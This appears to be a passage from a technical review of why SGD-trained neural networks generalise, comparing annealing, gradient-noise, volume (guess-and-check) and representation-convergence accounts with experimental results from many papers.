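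The networks aged while their loss was falling. But they reached a loss close to zero, whereas a model glass with as many variables would need exponentially long to get below its high, wide minima. Crossing large barriers would have taken far longer than training did. Ageing appeared even in the network with one very wide hidden layer, which is thought to have no barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues conclude that training slows because more and more directions become flat, leaving little gradient to follow. After that, the weights diffuse slowly along the bottom of the landscape.

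The result changed when the hidden layer had 10 units instead of 10,000. The loss stalled well above zero, and the weights moved like particles in a glass, first held near one place and then slowly escaping. Barriers may therefore matter for networks that are too small to fit their data.

In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) repeated the comparison with real thermal noise. They avoided SGD for these measurements because its noise is "highly unphysical", in that it changes over time and is correlated from one step to the next. They trained about 10,000 small networks to tell odd digits from even ones, using SGD until each network reached a low-loss region and then switching to thermal noise at a fixed temperature.

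In the overparameterised networks, the time the weights took to move a set distance was proportional to 1/T, so halving the temperature doubled it. This is the pattern of free diffusion across a flat landscape. If the weights had been crossing barriers, the time would have grown exponentially as T fell. These networks never aged. Networks that were too small, or that had a penalty on large weights, did age at low temperatures, but they lacked the defining signs of a glass. Their weights weren't held in place for a while before breaking free, and the time they needed to move didn't grow without limit at any temperature above zero.

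These studies make it unlikely that overparameterised networks reach a low loss by climbing over large barriers. They provide less evidence about which of many low-loss regions a network ends up in, because the descent may determine that before the weights start to diffuse.

### Cooling

Baity-Jesi and colleagues compare training to a quench, in which a hot material is cooled suddenly, rather than to annealing. The random starting weights correspond to a very high temperature, and SGD acts at a low temperature from its first steps.

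In an ordinary training run, a network can reach equilibrium in steep directions but not in flat ones. When the learning rate drops to a new value η, the excess loss left over from the old temperature is multiplied by about 1 − 2ηh at each step, where h is the curvature in the given direction. At η = 0.01, half of the excess is gone after about 35 steps if h = 1, but only after about 350,000 steps if h = 0.0001.

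Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, built a theory on this difference. They picture the loss as a river at the bottom of a steep valley. Training moves slowly along the river while noise shakes the parameters between the valley walls. To test this, they trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 10,000 steps. After a warmup, they held the learning rate at 0.0006 for 7,000 steps and then lowered it to various final values over the last 1,000. Except at very low final rates, the final loss closely followed

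3.145 + 110 × (final learning rate)

This fits the annealing account, in which the excess loss in each steep direction is proportional to the temperature. From the slope, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 5 million directions, or 4% of the total, are steep. The loss was lowest at a final learning rate of about 0.00005 and rose at lower rates, which they attribute to cooling too fast. In annealing, lowering the temperature doesn't change the size of the proposed moves, but in SGD the learning rate controls both the temperature and the speed, so at a very low rate SGD moves too slowly to remove the excess loss.

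This kind of cooling can nevertheless be quick. For a single valley, Liu and colleagues derive the schedule that removes the excess loss fastest, in which the learning rate falls roughly as 1/t. With h = 1, the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in about 80 steps. The logarithmic schedule that guarantees a global minimum in annealing, with c = 1, would need about 10⁴³ steps to lower T by the same amount. Settling to the bottom of one valley is faster because it doesn't require crossing barriers.

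Other work on language models also supports this more modest role for cooling. *Straight to Zero* (2025) recommends lowering the learning rate linearly to zero, and argues that this helps mainly by reducing gradient noise late in training. The best final rate for GPT-2 small was above zero, but the decay there took place only in the last tenth of the run, so the two results need not conflict.

If decay only removes noise, it should matter less when there is little noise. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) tested this with batches of 4,096, larger than is practical. Except in the shortest runs, a constant learning rate with the weights averaged over recent steps generally did better than a standard decay. Averaging finds the middle of the valley while noise is still moving the parameters, so it gives the benefit of cooling without lowering the learning rate. If training depended on slow cooling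 to find the right region, it should have done worse without the decay.

### Training without gradient noise

The most direct test is to remove the noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 using all 50,000 images at every step. With the usual settings for SGD, this did badly, so they changed the settings one group at a time:

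| Training method | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer run and gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the gradient's size | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient-size penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The first gap of 20 percentage points is not strong evidence for noise, because SGD made 390 times as many updates over the same 300 passes through the data. More updates, with a limit on their size, recovered about 18 of the 20 points. The training loss was then similar to SGD's, so the gap had mostly been due to optimisation. The remaining 2 points came from adding the penalty in the last row, which the hidden-penalty account derives for SGD. Here it was calculated over fixed blocks of 32 images, without any randomness.

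Adding the same penalty to ordinary SGD hardly changed its accuracy, as expected if SGD already has the penalty's effect. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient, with the original settings, gave 61% accuracy in one version and 79% in another. The last 2 percentage points therefore seem to depend on the average effect of batch noise on the path, which a formula can imitate, rather than on random motion.

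These runs still cropped and flipped the images at random. To remove this last source of randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on the enlarged set. Full-batch training reached 95.11%, and SGD on the same images reached 95.20%. Without altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17% and retuned SGD reached 90.07%.

This shows that image classifiers can generalise without random batches. The noise may still have an effect, because full-batch training needed a penalty modelled on that effect to match SGD. The researchers compared the networks' accuracy but not the activity in their hidden layers, so the two kinds of network may have learned different features.

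### One pass through the data

Large language models are mostly trained on each piece of text only once. A network trained this way never returns to examples it has memorised, so its gradient noise doesn't vanish. If noise helps because it acts as a temperature, it should help in this kind of training.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared small and large batches by training a ResNet18 on five million artificial images in the style of CIFAR10, GPT-2 small on web text, and a third network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the networks made many passes through a small part of the data, large batches did better at first, but small batches ended with a lower loss on new data. In a single pass (or, for ImageNet, ten passes with random alterations), large batches did better throughout. The comparisons used equal numbers of updates, so they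 don't account for the extra computation that large batches need.

Vyas and colleagues tested whether noisier runs did worse because they took a different route or because they followed the same route less accurately. They trained GPT-2 small with batches of 64, then switched to batches of 512 after 2,880 steps without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the time-shifted loss curve of a run that had used batches of 512 from the start. Switching from large batches to small ones raised the loss to the curve of a small-batch run. The researchers call the shared route the "golden path" and propose that noise affects how fast and how steadily training moves along it, but not where it leads.

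Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the networks assigned to each possible answer. After the switch, the formerly noisy network differed from a large-batch network about as much as two large-batch networks with different random starts differed from each other. The differences caused by random starts could have hidden a smaller effect of noise, but the result held when they repeated the image experiment with all the networks starting from the same weights.

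One proposed test of the annealing account was to change the temperature at a fixed step size and see whether the representations change. This experiment is close to that test. Its result counts against the account, at least for the function the network computes, but nobody compared the hidden layers.

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues seem to disagree in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025). They trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, and every optimiser they tried did best with the smallest batches. Earlier studies had found small batches to be unstable with Adam. The researchers attribute this instability to a setting that controls how long past gradients affect Adam's updates, which others had kept fixed per step instead of per token.

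The two results measure different things. Marek and colleagues gave every run the same amount of text. With sequences of 512 tokens, that allows about 1.2 million updates at a batch size of 1 but only 286 at a batch size of 4,096, so small batches can do better simply by taking more steps. Marek and colleagues explain that with large batches, the optimiser has to take large steps, which are harder to get right. They don't claim that noise leads to a better kind of solution. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, batch sizes of 1 and 512 reached a similar lowest loss once both were well tuned.

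### A temperature within the valley

The annealing comparison holds only locally. In the steep directions around the current position, gradient noise keeps the loss above the valley floor by an amount that rises with the learning rate, and lowering the rate or enlarging the batch removes most of the excess. For example, the loss dropped sharply when Vyas and colleagues switched to larger batches. The comparison works best for networks that can't fit their data exactly, including language models trained in a single pass, because their gradient noise never disappears.

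The evidence doesn't support the idea that SGD does what annealing was designed to do, which is to climb out of poor regions and settle into better ones as it slowly cools. The temperature is steadiest in single-pass training, but Vyas and colleagues found that noise didn't lead to better solutions there. Noise did lead to better solutions when networks saw the same data many times, but in that setting the noise fades as the fit becomes perfect. Geiping and colleagues also got nearly the same accuracy by using a penalty without any randomness. For those networks, the hidden-penalty account explains the benefit of small batches better than a temperature does.

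## Would random search reach the same solutions?

Full-batch training removes the noise from SGD but keeps the gradient. Testing the volume account requires removing the gradient too, by comparing trained networks with networks whose random weights happen to fit the same data. If both generalise equally well, the architecture and the data mostly explain which solutions training finds. If trained networks generalise much better, gradient descent itself also favours solutions that generalise.

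### Guess and check

The most direct version of the test is guess and check, which has two steps:

1. Draw all the network's parameters at random.
2. Keep the network if it classifies every training example correctly. Otherwise, discard it and draw again.

Guess and check finds each function that fits the training data with probability proportional to the volume of parameter space it occupies. This is the same as sampling from a Bayesian posterior that rules out any network that makes a mistake on that data.

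Random search works only on tiny training sets. A network that labelled images by coin toss would fit 16 images from two classes about once in 65,000 draws, and 32 images about once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes and random labels, fitting 30 images would take about 10³⁰ draws.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, found that guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They used LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 10,000 parameters and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. Fitting the training images did not guarantee good accuracy, because such a network can fit them and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Chiang and colleagues concluded that solutions that generalise well take up more of the parameter space than those that generalise badly.

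Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network lowers its loss without changing its predictions, so they normalised the weights and compared only networks with similar normalised losses. According to slides from a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most of the random networks that fit the data have higher losses. But SGD may find better solutions by reaching a lower normalised loss. If so, the grouping removes part of the effect that the test is supposed to measure.

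### Sixteen images

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found another problem, which is that the result depends on the starting weights. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3% and the guess-and-check average hardly changed.

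The original starting weights were so large that SGD almost stopped once it had fitted the data. Large weights produce large scores, and correctly classified examples with large scores contribute almost no gradient, so SGD has little gradient left to widen the margin. Guess and check isn't affected, because rescaling a layer of these networks changes the size of the score but not its sign. The path account described earlier also includes reasons to expect the scale of the starting weights to matter for SGD.

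Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. Almost all improved, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from an ordinary random start. This is strong evidence that, with so few images, SGD tends to find solutions that fill only a small part of the fitting volume. The ResNet18 that had memorised random labels stayed near its bad start, but the random LeNets probably improved because their scores were still small, which gave them useful gradients.

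Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, using LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets. Widening the networks improved SGD but made little difference to guess and check's accuracy or its chance of fitting the data. The wider LeNets trained with SGD also had larger margins. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate, while SGD either stayed about the same or got worse. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do very well with enough data.

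Chiang and colleagues reported that width also helps guess and check, but this result depends on how the loss is normalised. Among random networks with similar losses, wider ones were more accurate under the original normalisation but less accurate under one based on how sharply the output responds to the input. Peleg and Hein avoided this problem by relying mainly on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

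### Comparing the probability of each function

Average accuracy is a crude comparison because two methods can make the same number of mistakes on different images. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2020) compared how often SGD and random sampling arrive at each function. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ different functions.

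To estimate SGD's probabilities, they trained a million networks from different random starts, stopped each one when it first fitted all the training data, and counted how often each set of test labels appeared. Other experiments used between 10,000 and a million networks. With 10,000 images, guessing random networks until one fitted would have been hopeless, so they used a Gaussian process, an approximation that treats a random network's outputs as jointly normal and becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide. This let them sample the test labels given the training labels without searching for networks that fit.

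For the most common functions, the probabilities under SGD and the Gaussian process typically agreed to within a factor of ten. That is a small disagreement, because the average probability across the 10³⁰ functions is only about 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

The result is less surprising given that both methods misclassified only one or two images in a typical set of 100. Mingard and colleagues found that they could estimate a function's probability quite well by multiplying the error rates for each image. Much of the agreement therefore arises because SGD and random sampling tend to misclassify the same images. This is still evidence of a shared bias, but weaker evidence than independent agreement on 100 labels would be.

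Mingard and colleagues explain the match by relating the volume of parameters that compute a function to the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. The volume gives the function's probability under random sampling, and its probability under SGD depends on the basin. If the volume varies by many orders of magnitude between functions, basin size should roughly follow it, even if SGD never reaches equilibrium.

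The explanation predicts a weaker match when functions differ less in volume, and randomising 20% of the training labels did weaken the match. The average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. Training still found most of the high-volume functions, but it usually ended at other functions.

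Mingard and colleagues treat the optimiser's remaining effects as second-order. They separate why overparameterised networks generalise at all from how to improve them further. The optimiser's effects can still be large in practice. With Adam, for example, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

### What changes with more data

Peleg and Hein used 16 images and Mingard and colleagues used 10,000, a difference that may explain much of their disagreement. Mingard and colleagues found that the match tightened as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

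*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* tested training sets of sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each set to +1 or −1. Since random draws would almost never fit that many images, the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy.

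The algorithm flips a few weights at a time. Suppose it currently estimates that one combination of accuracies is 1,000 times as common as another. It then always accepts a move from the common combination to the rare one, but accepts the reverse move only one time in 1,000. After every step it raises its estimate for the combination it is in, which makes it less likely to return there. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates show their relative volumes. The researchers could then find the test accuracy that random sampling would most likely give, without drawing a fitting network by luck.

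SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, across three architectures and two image datasets. This fits both earlier results, although networks whose weights can take only two values may behave differently from ordinary networks.

One likely reason is that each added example eliminates some bad solutions, while solutions that also fit the new example keep their volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (*Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, 2025) measured the volumes of minima with different amounts of data. They found sharp minima that generalised well but were so small that training was unlikely to find them. With more data, these minima became larger relative to the others.

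Random sampling can even do better than SGD. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, treated the weights as atoms and the loss as energy, then estimated the entropy, or log volume, of each combination of training loss and test performance with methods related to Wang–Landau. For each training loss, they compared the test performance with the highest entropy, or in the spiral task the average over the volume, with that of networks trained by SGD:

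| Task | Training examples | Parameters | High-entropy states compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two spirals apart | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Clearly better |
| Predicting house prices | 730 | 6,661 | Clearly better |
| Recognising digits | 250 | 362 | Generally better |
| Predicting a property of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or about equal |

If this result holds more widely, SGD generalises well because good solutions are common, but it doesn't sample them in proportion to their volume. Yang and colleagues suggest developing optimisers that reach the high-entropy states, perhaps using simulated annealing, which would give annealing a use that SGD doesn't already serve.

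However, the networks were unusually small. The digit classifier had about 1.4 parameters per training image, while the LeNets of Chiang and colleagues had more than 300. In another regression task, the high-entropy advantage shrank as Yang and colleagues widened the network, and had disappeared at 1,000 units per layer. This agrees with Peleg and Hein, who found that width helps SGD much more than it helps random search. The polymer result also provides little evidence about feature learning, because Yang and colleagues took the features from a fixed, pretrained language model and searched only the weights of a small network that made predictions from them.

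Direct sampling is impossible for large models, but researchers can estimate the volume around a solution that training has already found. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this for networks including language models, and reports that overfitted solutions have smaller volumes. This supports the link between volume and generalisation, but it doesn't show that volume determines which solutions training finds.

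### When random fits provably generalise

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that guess and check generalises if a small enough network could have produced the labels. Suppose one random network in a million computes exactly the true function. Such a network fits any training set, so guess and check usually stops within about a million draws. In effect, it chooses from about a million candidates, and a modest number of examples can rule out all the ones that generalise badly.

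Let p be the probability that a random network computes the true function. For a two-class task without label errors, the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

For p = 10⁻⁶, about 250 examples are enough to keep the error below 10% with 95% probability.

Suppose a large network has 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, and each weight has one of 16 possible values, including zero. Suppose also that a network with only three hidden units produced the labels. The large network computes the same function if three of its hidden units copy those of the small network and the other 97 have output weights of zero. This fixes 30 input weights and 100 output weights, and the other 970 weights can have any value, so p for the large network is at least 16⁻¹³⁰.

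By the formula, about 3,700 examples are then enough to guarantee an error below 10%, compared with about 30,600 if all 1,100 weights had to have particular values. Each extra hidden unit adds 11 weights, but only one of them must have a particular value, so the requirement rises by about 28 examples. The calculation makes the volume explanation precise, but it assumes that the true function is simple for this kind of network.

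Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved that with enough examples, almost every solution is exactly right. The number needed is at most

(dimension of the parameter space) − (dimension of the set of correct parameters) + 1

In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the parameter space has two dimensions and the correct solutions form a one-dimensional curve, so two examples are enough. In general, each example removes at least one dimension from the set of parameters that fit the data, until almost all the remaining parameters are correct solutions. Large networks may need few examples if their set of correct solutions also has many dimensions.

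Beyond this threshold, any method that finds a typical solution would succeed. But the theorem requires noise-free numerical targets, a network that can represent the true function exactly, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. SGD could also end at a wrong solution, since wrong solutions can exist even though they have no volume.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check can also fail for networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix by multiplying weight matrices together. As these networks become wider, guess and check falls to the level of chance, while gradient descent can still generalise. As they become deeper, guess and check comes to generalise perfectly.

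A small matrix illustrates both effects. Suppose the first row is (1, 2), and the second row starts with 2 and has one missing entry. If the rows are multiples of each other, the missing entry must be 4. In a very wide random network, the four entries of the product of the weight matrices are almost independent, so knowing three of them barely helps predict the fourth. In a very deep one, a single pattern dominates the product, which makes the rows almost multiples of each other. Any such network that fits the three known entries therefore predicts a value close to 4.

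This result about width doesn't contradict Buzaglo and colleagues, because the number of examples they require also grows with width and eventually exceeds any fixed number. Depth helps here, whereas Peleg and Hein found the opposite for images. Depth pushes random matrix products towards a single pattern, which helps when the true matrix has one, but the same bias may not help with images of digits.

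### Features in random networks

Critics object that the approximation Mingard and colleagues used cannot show what learned features contribute. In an infinitely wide random network, fitting the data changes only how the last layer combines the hidden units, which stay random. A trained network might develop a unit that detects cars, while the random network would have to combine a huge number of random features that happen to separate the cars in the training set. Such a combination might work for simple digits but fail on harder tasks.

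The researchers reply that they use the approximation only to measure how much volume each function occupies near typical starting weights, so it doesn't have to reproduce the inside of a trained network. They conjecture that learning features lets a narrow network fit the data but doesn't lead it to a better function among those that fit. A wide random layer already contains enough useful features, but a narrow network has to change its early layers to get them.

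They accept that a proper test would compare trained and random networks of the same finite width. Peleg and Hein made this comparison and found a large difference, which counts against the conjecture for very small training sets. The conjecture remains untested at the scale where feature learning should matter most, because guess and check is infeasible there.

Mingard and colleagues also tested an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent, in a limit where the features stay fixed. Its average error was close to SGD's (1.69% versus 1.88%), but similar accuracy did not mean that the two methods found the same functions. About a third of the time, SGD found a function that the infinitely wide network never produced in ten million samples.

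The solutions the two methods find can differ more in their internal features than in the functions they compute. Suppose guess and check draws a and b between 0 and 2 for the two-weight network and keeps the pairs whose product is very close to 1. These pairs range from (0.5, 2) to (2, 0.5), so the hidden activity varies fourfold. Gradient flow from small, equal weights always ends at (1, 1). Measuring accuracy would not reveal this difference between the methods.

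None of these experiments compared the hidden layers of random and trained networks. Researchers could do so with LeNets like those of Peleg and Hein, but 16 training images may contain too little structure for either method to produce the kinds of features found in large models.

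## Do separately trained networks reach the same representations?

Networks with equal accuracy can still have different features, which we can test for by comparing the hidden layers of separately trained networks. The accounts predict different results. If SGD anneals well, runs with the same temperature schedule should end with similar representations wherever they start. If the training path determines the solution, differences due to the starting point should persist. If the data determine the features, networks should have similar representations even when their optimisers differ. The hidden penalty should also remove the effect of the starting point, but only if noise persists for long enough. The volume account makes a less specific prediction because it mainly concerns the functions that networks compute.

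Good annealing and strong regularities in the data would both make separately trained networks agree, so agreement alone can't show which is responsible. Telling them apart requires changing the seed, the optimiser and the data one at a time. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, usually both the starting weights and the order of the data.

### Vision and language models compared

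*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of agreement between separately trained networks. It argues that networks trained on different kinds of data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" mainly compares two networks by finding each input's k nearest neighbours in a set of inputs, first by the hidden patterns in one network and then by those in the other. An input's score is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, so if k is 10 and they share three, the score is 0.3. Rotating or rescaling a hidden layer doesn't change the average score over all inputs. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other.

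Huh and colleagues compared vision with language by giving Wikipedia images to one model and the matching captions to the other. Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, but the similarity score reached only 0.16. With k = 10 and 1,024 pairs, that is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 by chance. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

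Huh and colleagues offer an argument for convergence that resembles the data account. If every event in the world corresponded to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, two events would occur together equally often in both kinds of data. An idealised learner that turns these frequencies into similarities would then get the same result from either. As a partial check, the co-occurrence of colours in images and in text gives roughly the same layout, which also matches human perception. But real images and sentences don't correspond one to one, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks can't converge fully if their inputs contain different information.

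### The result depends on the measure

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that larger models can look more similar for purely statistical reasons. CKA, a common measure, compares two networks' full tables of similarities between inputs. Two sets of random noise, each with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, score about 0.5 out of 1, and wider layers score higher. Deeper models also provide more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score found by chance.

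To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then rescaled the real scores so that any score within the normal range for shuffled data counted as zero. This lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

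*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it links all the inputs into the tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. This overlap also generally grew with model capacity after the correction.

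They then gave shared links less weight if their lengths differed between models. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link keeps 91% of its weight under the most tolerant of three settings and less than 0.1% under the middle one. Under stricter settings, agreement was weaker and grew less with capacity, both locally and globally. Models therefore seem to converge on which inputs belong together, at both scales, but much less on how far apart they are.

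Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million. When the comparison used each item's 10 nearest neighbours, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When it used the nearest 1% of the set, the score was stable. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but order the members of a category differently. The rise in agreement as language models improve also levelled off for recent models, with improvement measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

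Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored much higher, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged sets. This is good evidence that the data affect the finer structure, but weaker evidence that separately designed models agree, because some of the pairs were close relatives, such as two sizes of the same language model. Similarity also doesn't show that the shared features are accurate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to establish a shared representation of reality, since networks might all pick up the same spurious correlation.

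### A proof of perfect alignment

Agreement could also come from the optimiser. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study a deep linear network placed between fixed layers:

f(x) = M₂ W_D ⋯ W₂W₁ M₁x

Training changes only the W matrices. The fixed, invertible matrices M₁ and M₂ represent the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can have different depths, widths and fixed layers. Each also receives its own invertible transformation of the inputs, which represents a different view of the same data. The targets are y = Vx + ε, where x is the original input, V is a fixed matrix and ε is random noise independent of x.

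Two layers are aligned if the dot products between their hidden patterns are the same for every pair of inputs, up to a constant factor shared by all pairs. Rotating a layer or scaling it uniformly therefore doesn't affect alignment. Almost all solutions are unaligned, because the weight matrices on either side of a hidden layer can distort it without changing the network's output, as in Braun and colleagues' elephant example.

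The theorem states that minimising the gradient-size penalty among these solutions aligns every hidden layer of one network with every hidden layer of the other, provided both are wide enough to represent V. The proof has four main steps:

1. As in the hidden-penalty account, the penalty is lowest when the gradients on the two sides of a hidden layer balance, here along every direction in the layer.
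2. The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of the activity entering it and the error signal coming back. At a solution, the only remaining error is ε. Because ε is independent of x, the average of products in the balance condition splits into a product of averages.
3. The balance then becomes a condition on one hidden layer. If h is its pattern and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, the average of hhᵀ must be proportional to the average of ggᵀ.
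4. Together with the requirement that the network computes V, this determines the hidden layer up to rotation and scale. The fixed layers and the input transformation cancel out.

Let Σₓ and Σ_ε be the covariance matrices of the inputs and the noise, taking the inputs to have mean zero. Let x̃ be the input rescaled so that its components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The solution then satisfies

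h(x) · h(x′) ∝ x̃ᵀ (KᵀK)^(1/2) x̃′, with K = Σ_ε^(1/2) V Σₓ^(1/2)

Everything on the right comes from the data. The optimiser removes the arbitrary choice of hidden layer, so the inputs, targets and noise determine which hidden layer the network learns.

For example, suppose two networks with one hidden layer must copy two uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, with equal noise on both targets. Network A receives the inputs unchanged, while network B receives the first input multiplied by 10. Minimising the gradient-size penalty makes both hidden layers respond equally to the two original inputs. With a small penalty on large weights instead, network A's hidden layer still responds equally, but network B's responds about 3.2 times as strongly to the first input as to the second.

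### Where the alignment breaks

Penalties on large weights are therefore one way to break the result, and Ziyin and Chuang describe several others:

- Gradient flow conserves quantities set by the starting weights, so networks with different starts keep different hidden layers.
- The aligned solution can be too sharp for the learning rate, in which case the edge of stability keeps training away from it.
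- Training can stop at a saddle or a poor local minimum.
- Transforming the targets, for instance by measuring one of them in centimetres instead of metres, changes the representation.
- Each network's inputs can contain features that the other's lack and that affect the targets.
- If the remaining errors depend on the input, the average in the second step no longer splits.

The last condition probably fails for language, where some contexts make the next word far more predictable than others.

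Ziyin and Chuang's theorem is about minima of the modified loss. They write that SGD finds only the aligned solutions, but they don't prove that an SGD run reaches such a minimum. The drift can also be slow, as it was in the two-weight network with noisy labels. Simon and colleagues say the gradient-size effect appears weaker than the curvature penalty. Unlike in a practical network, all the hidden layers in the aligned network are the same up to rotation and scale, so most of its layers add nothing useful.

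The theorem shows that networks can reach the same representations without the causes Huh and colleagues proposed, which were broader training tasks, greater capacity and a bias towards simple functions. All the competing solutions in the theorem compute the same function.

### When training forgets its start

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks still depend on their starting weights. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR10 and varied the scale of the random starting weights by a factor of 25. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, networks at every scale reached at least 99.5% training accuracy, but average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left the gap almost unchanged.

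Other training recipes reduced it:

| Training with batches of 128 | Gap in test accuracy between starting scales |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 points |
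| Well-tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and altered images | 0.0 points |

SGD behaves as the path account predicts at a low learning rate, but not with the usual training recipe. Forgetting under plain SGD roughly followed the sum of η²/B over all steps, so a tenfold increase in the learning rate should make each step erase about 100 times as much. The two-weight network with noisy labels follows a similar rule. This scaling fits the gradual drift described by the hidden-penalty account better than it fits jumps over barriers, which would become exponentially more frequent as the temperature rose.

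The experiment changes only the scale of the initial weights. Because these networks normalise their hidden activity, larger weights also make each update smaller relative to the weights, so some of the gap may reflect slower feature learning. Das and colleagues measured accuracy and the size of the weights, but not representations.

### Early differences that later training does not undo

A critical period is an early stage of training whose effects later training can't reverse. The ResNet18 that first memorised random labels is one example, although Damian and colleagues found that adding label noise let such a network recover. Yang and Park (2026) provide a clearer test in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, because they knew what a good representation should look like.

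Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data contained no coordinates, so the models had to learn a map from the statements. The runs differed only in their starting weights and data order, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on a new task about the angle between two lines joining cities. In each fine-tuning example, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. The test examples mixed cities from the two groups.

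Most models learned the examples well, with a median accuracy of 89% on new questions within a group. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 models scored no higher than the range Yang and Park treat as failure. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the original seed. Performance also depended on the combination of starting weights and data order. When the researchers combined one run's starting weights with another's data order, a run's original score didn't predict how well its weights worked with other orders or how well its order worked with other weights.

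To show that the representation caused these differences, they trained two poor models to imitate the hidden patterns of a good one. After fine-tuning, the two models' accuracy on mixed questions rose to about 28%. Imitating the good model's outputs instead left it at about 7%. In a separate version, supplying the true coordinates raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while the coordinates of the wrong cities didn't help.

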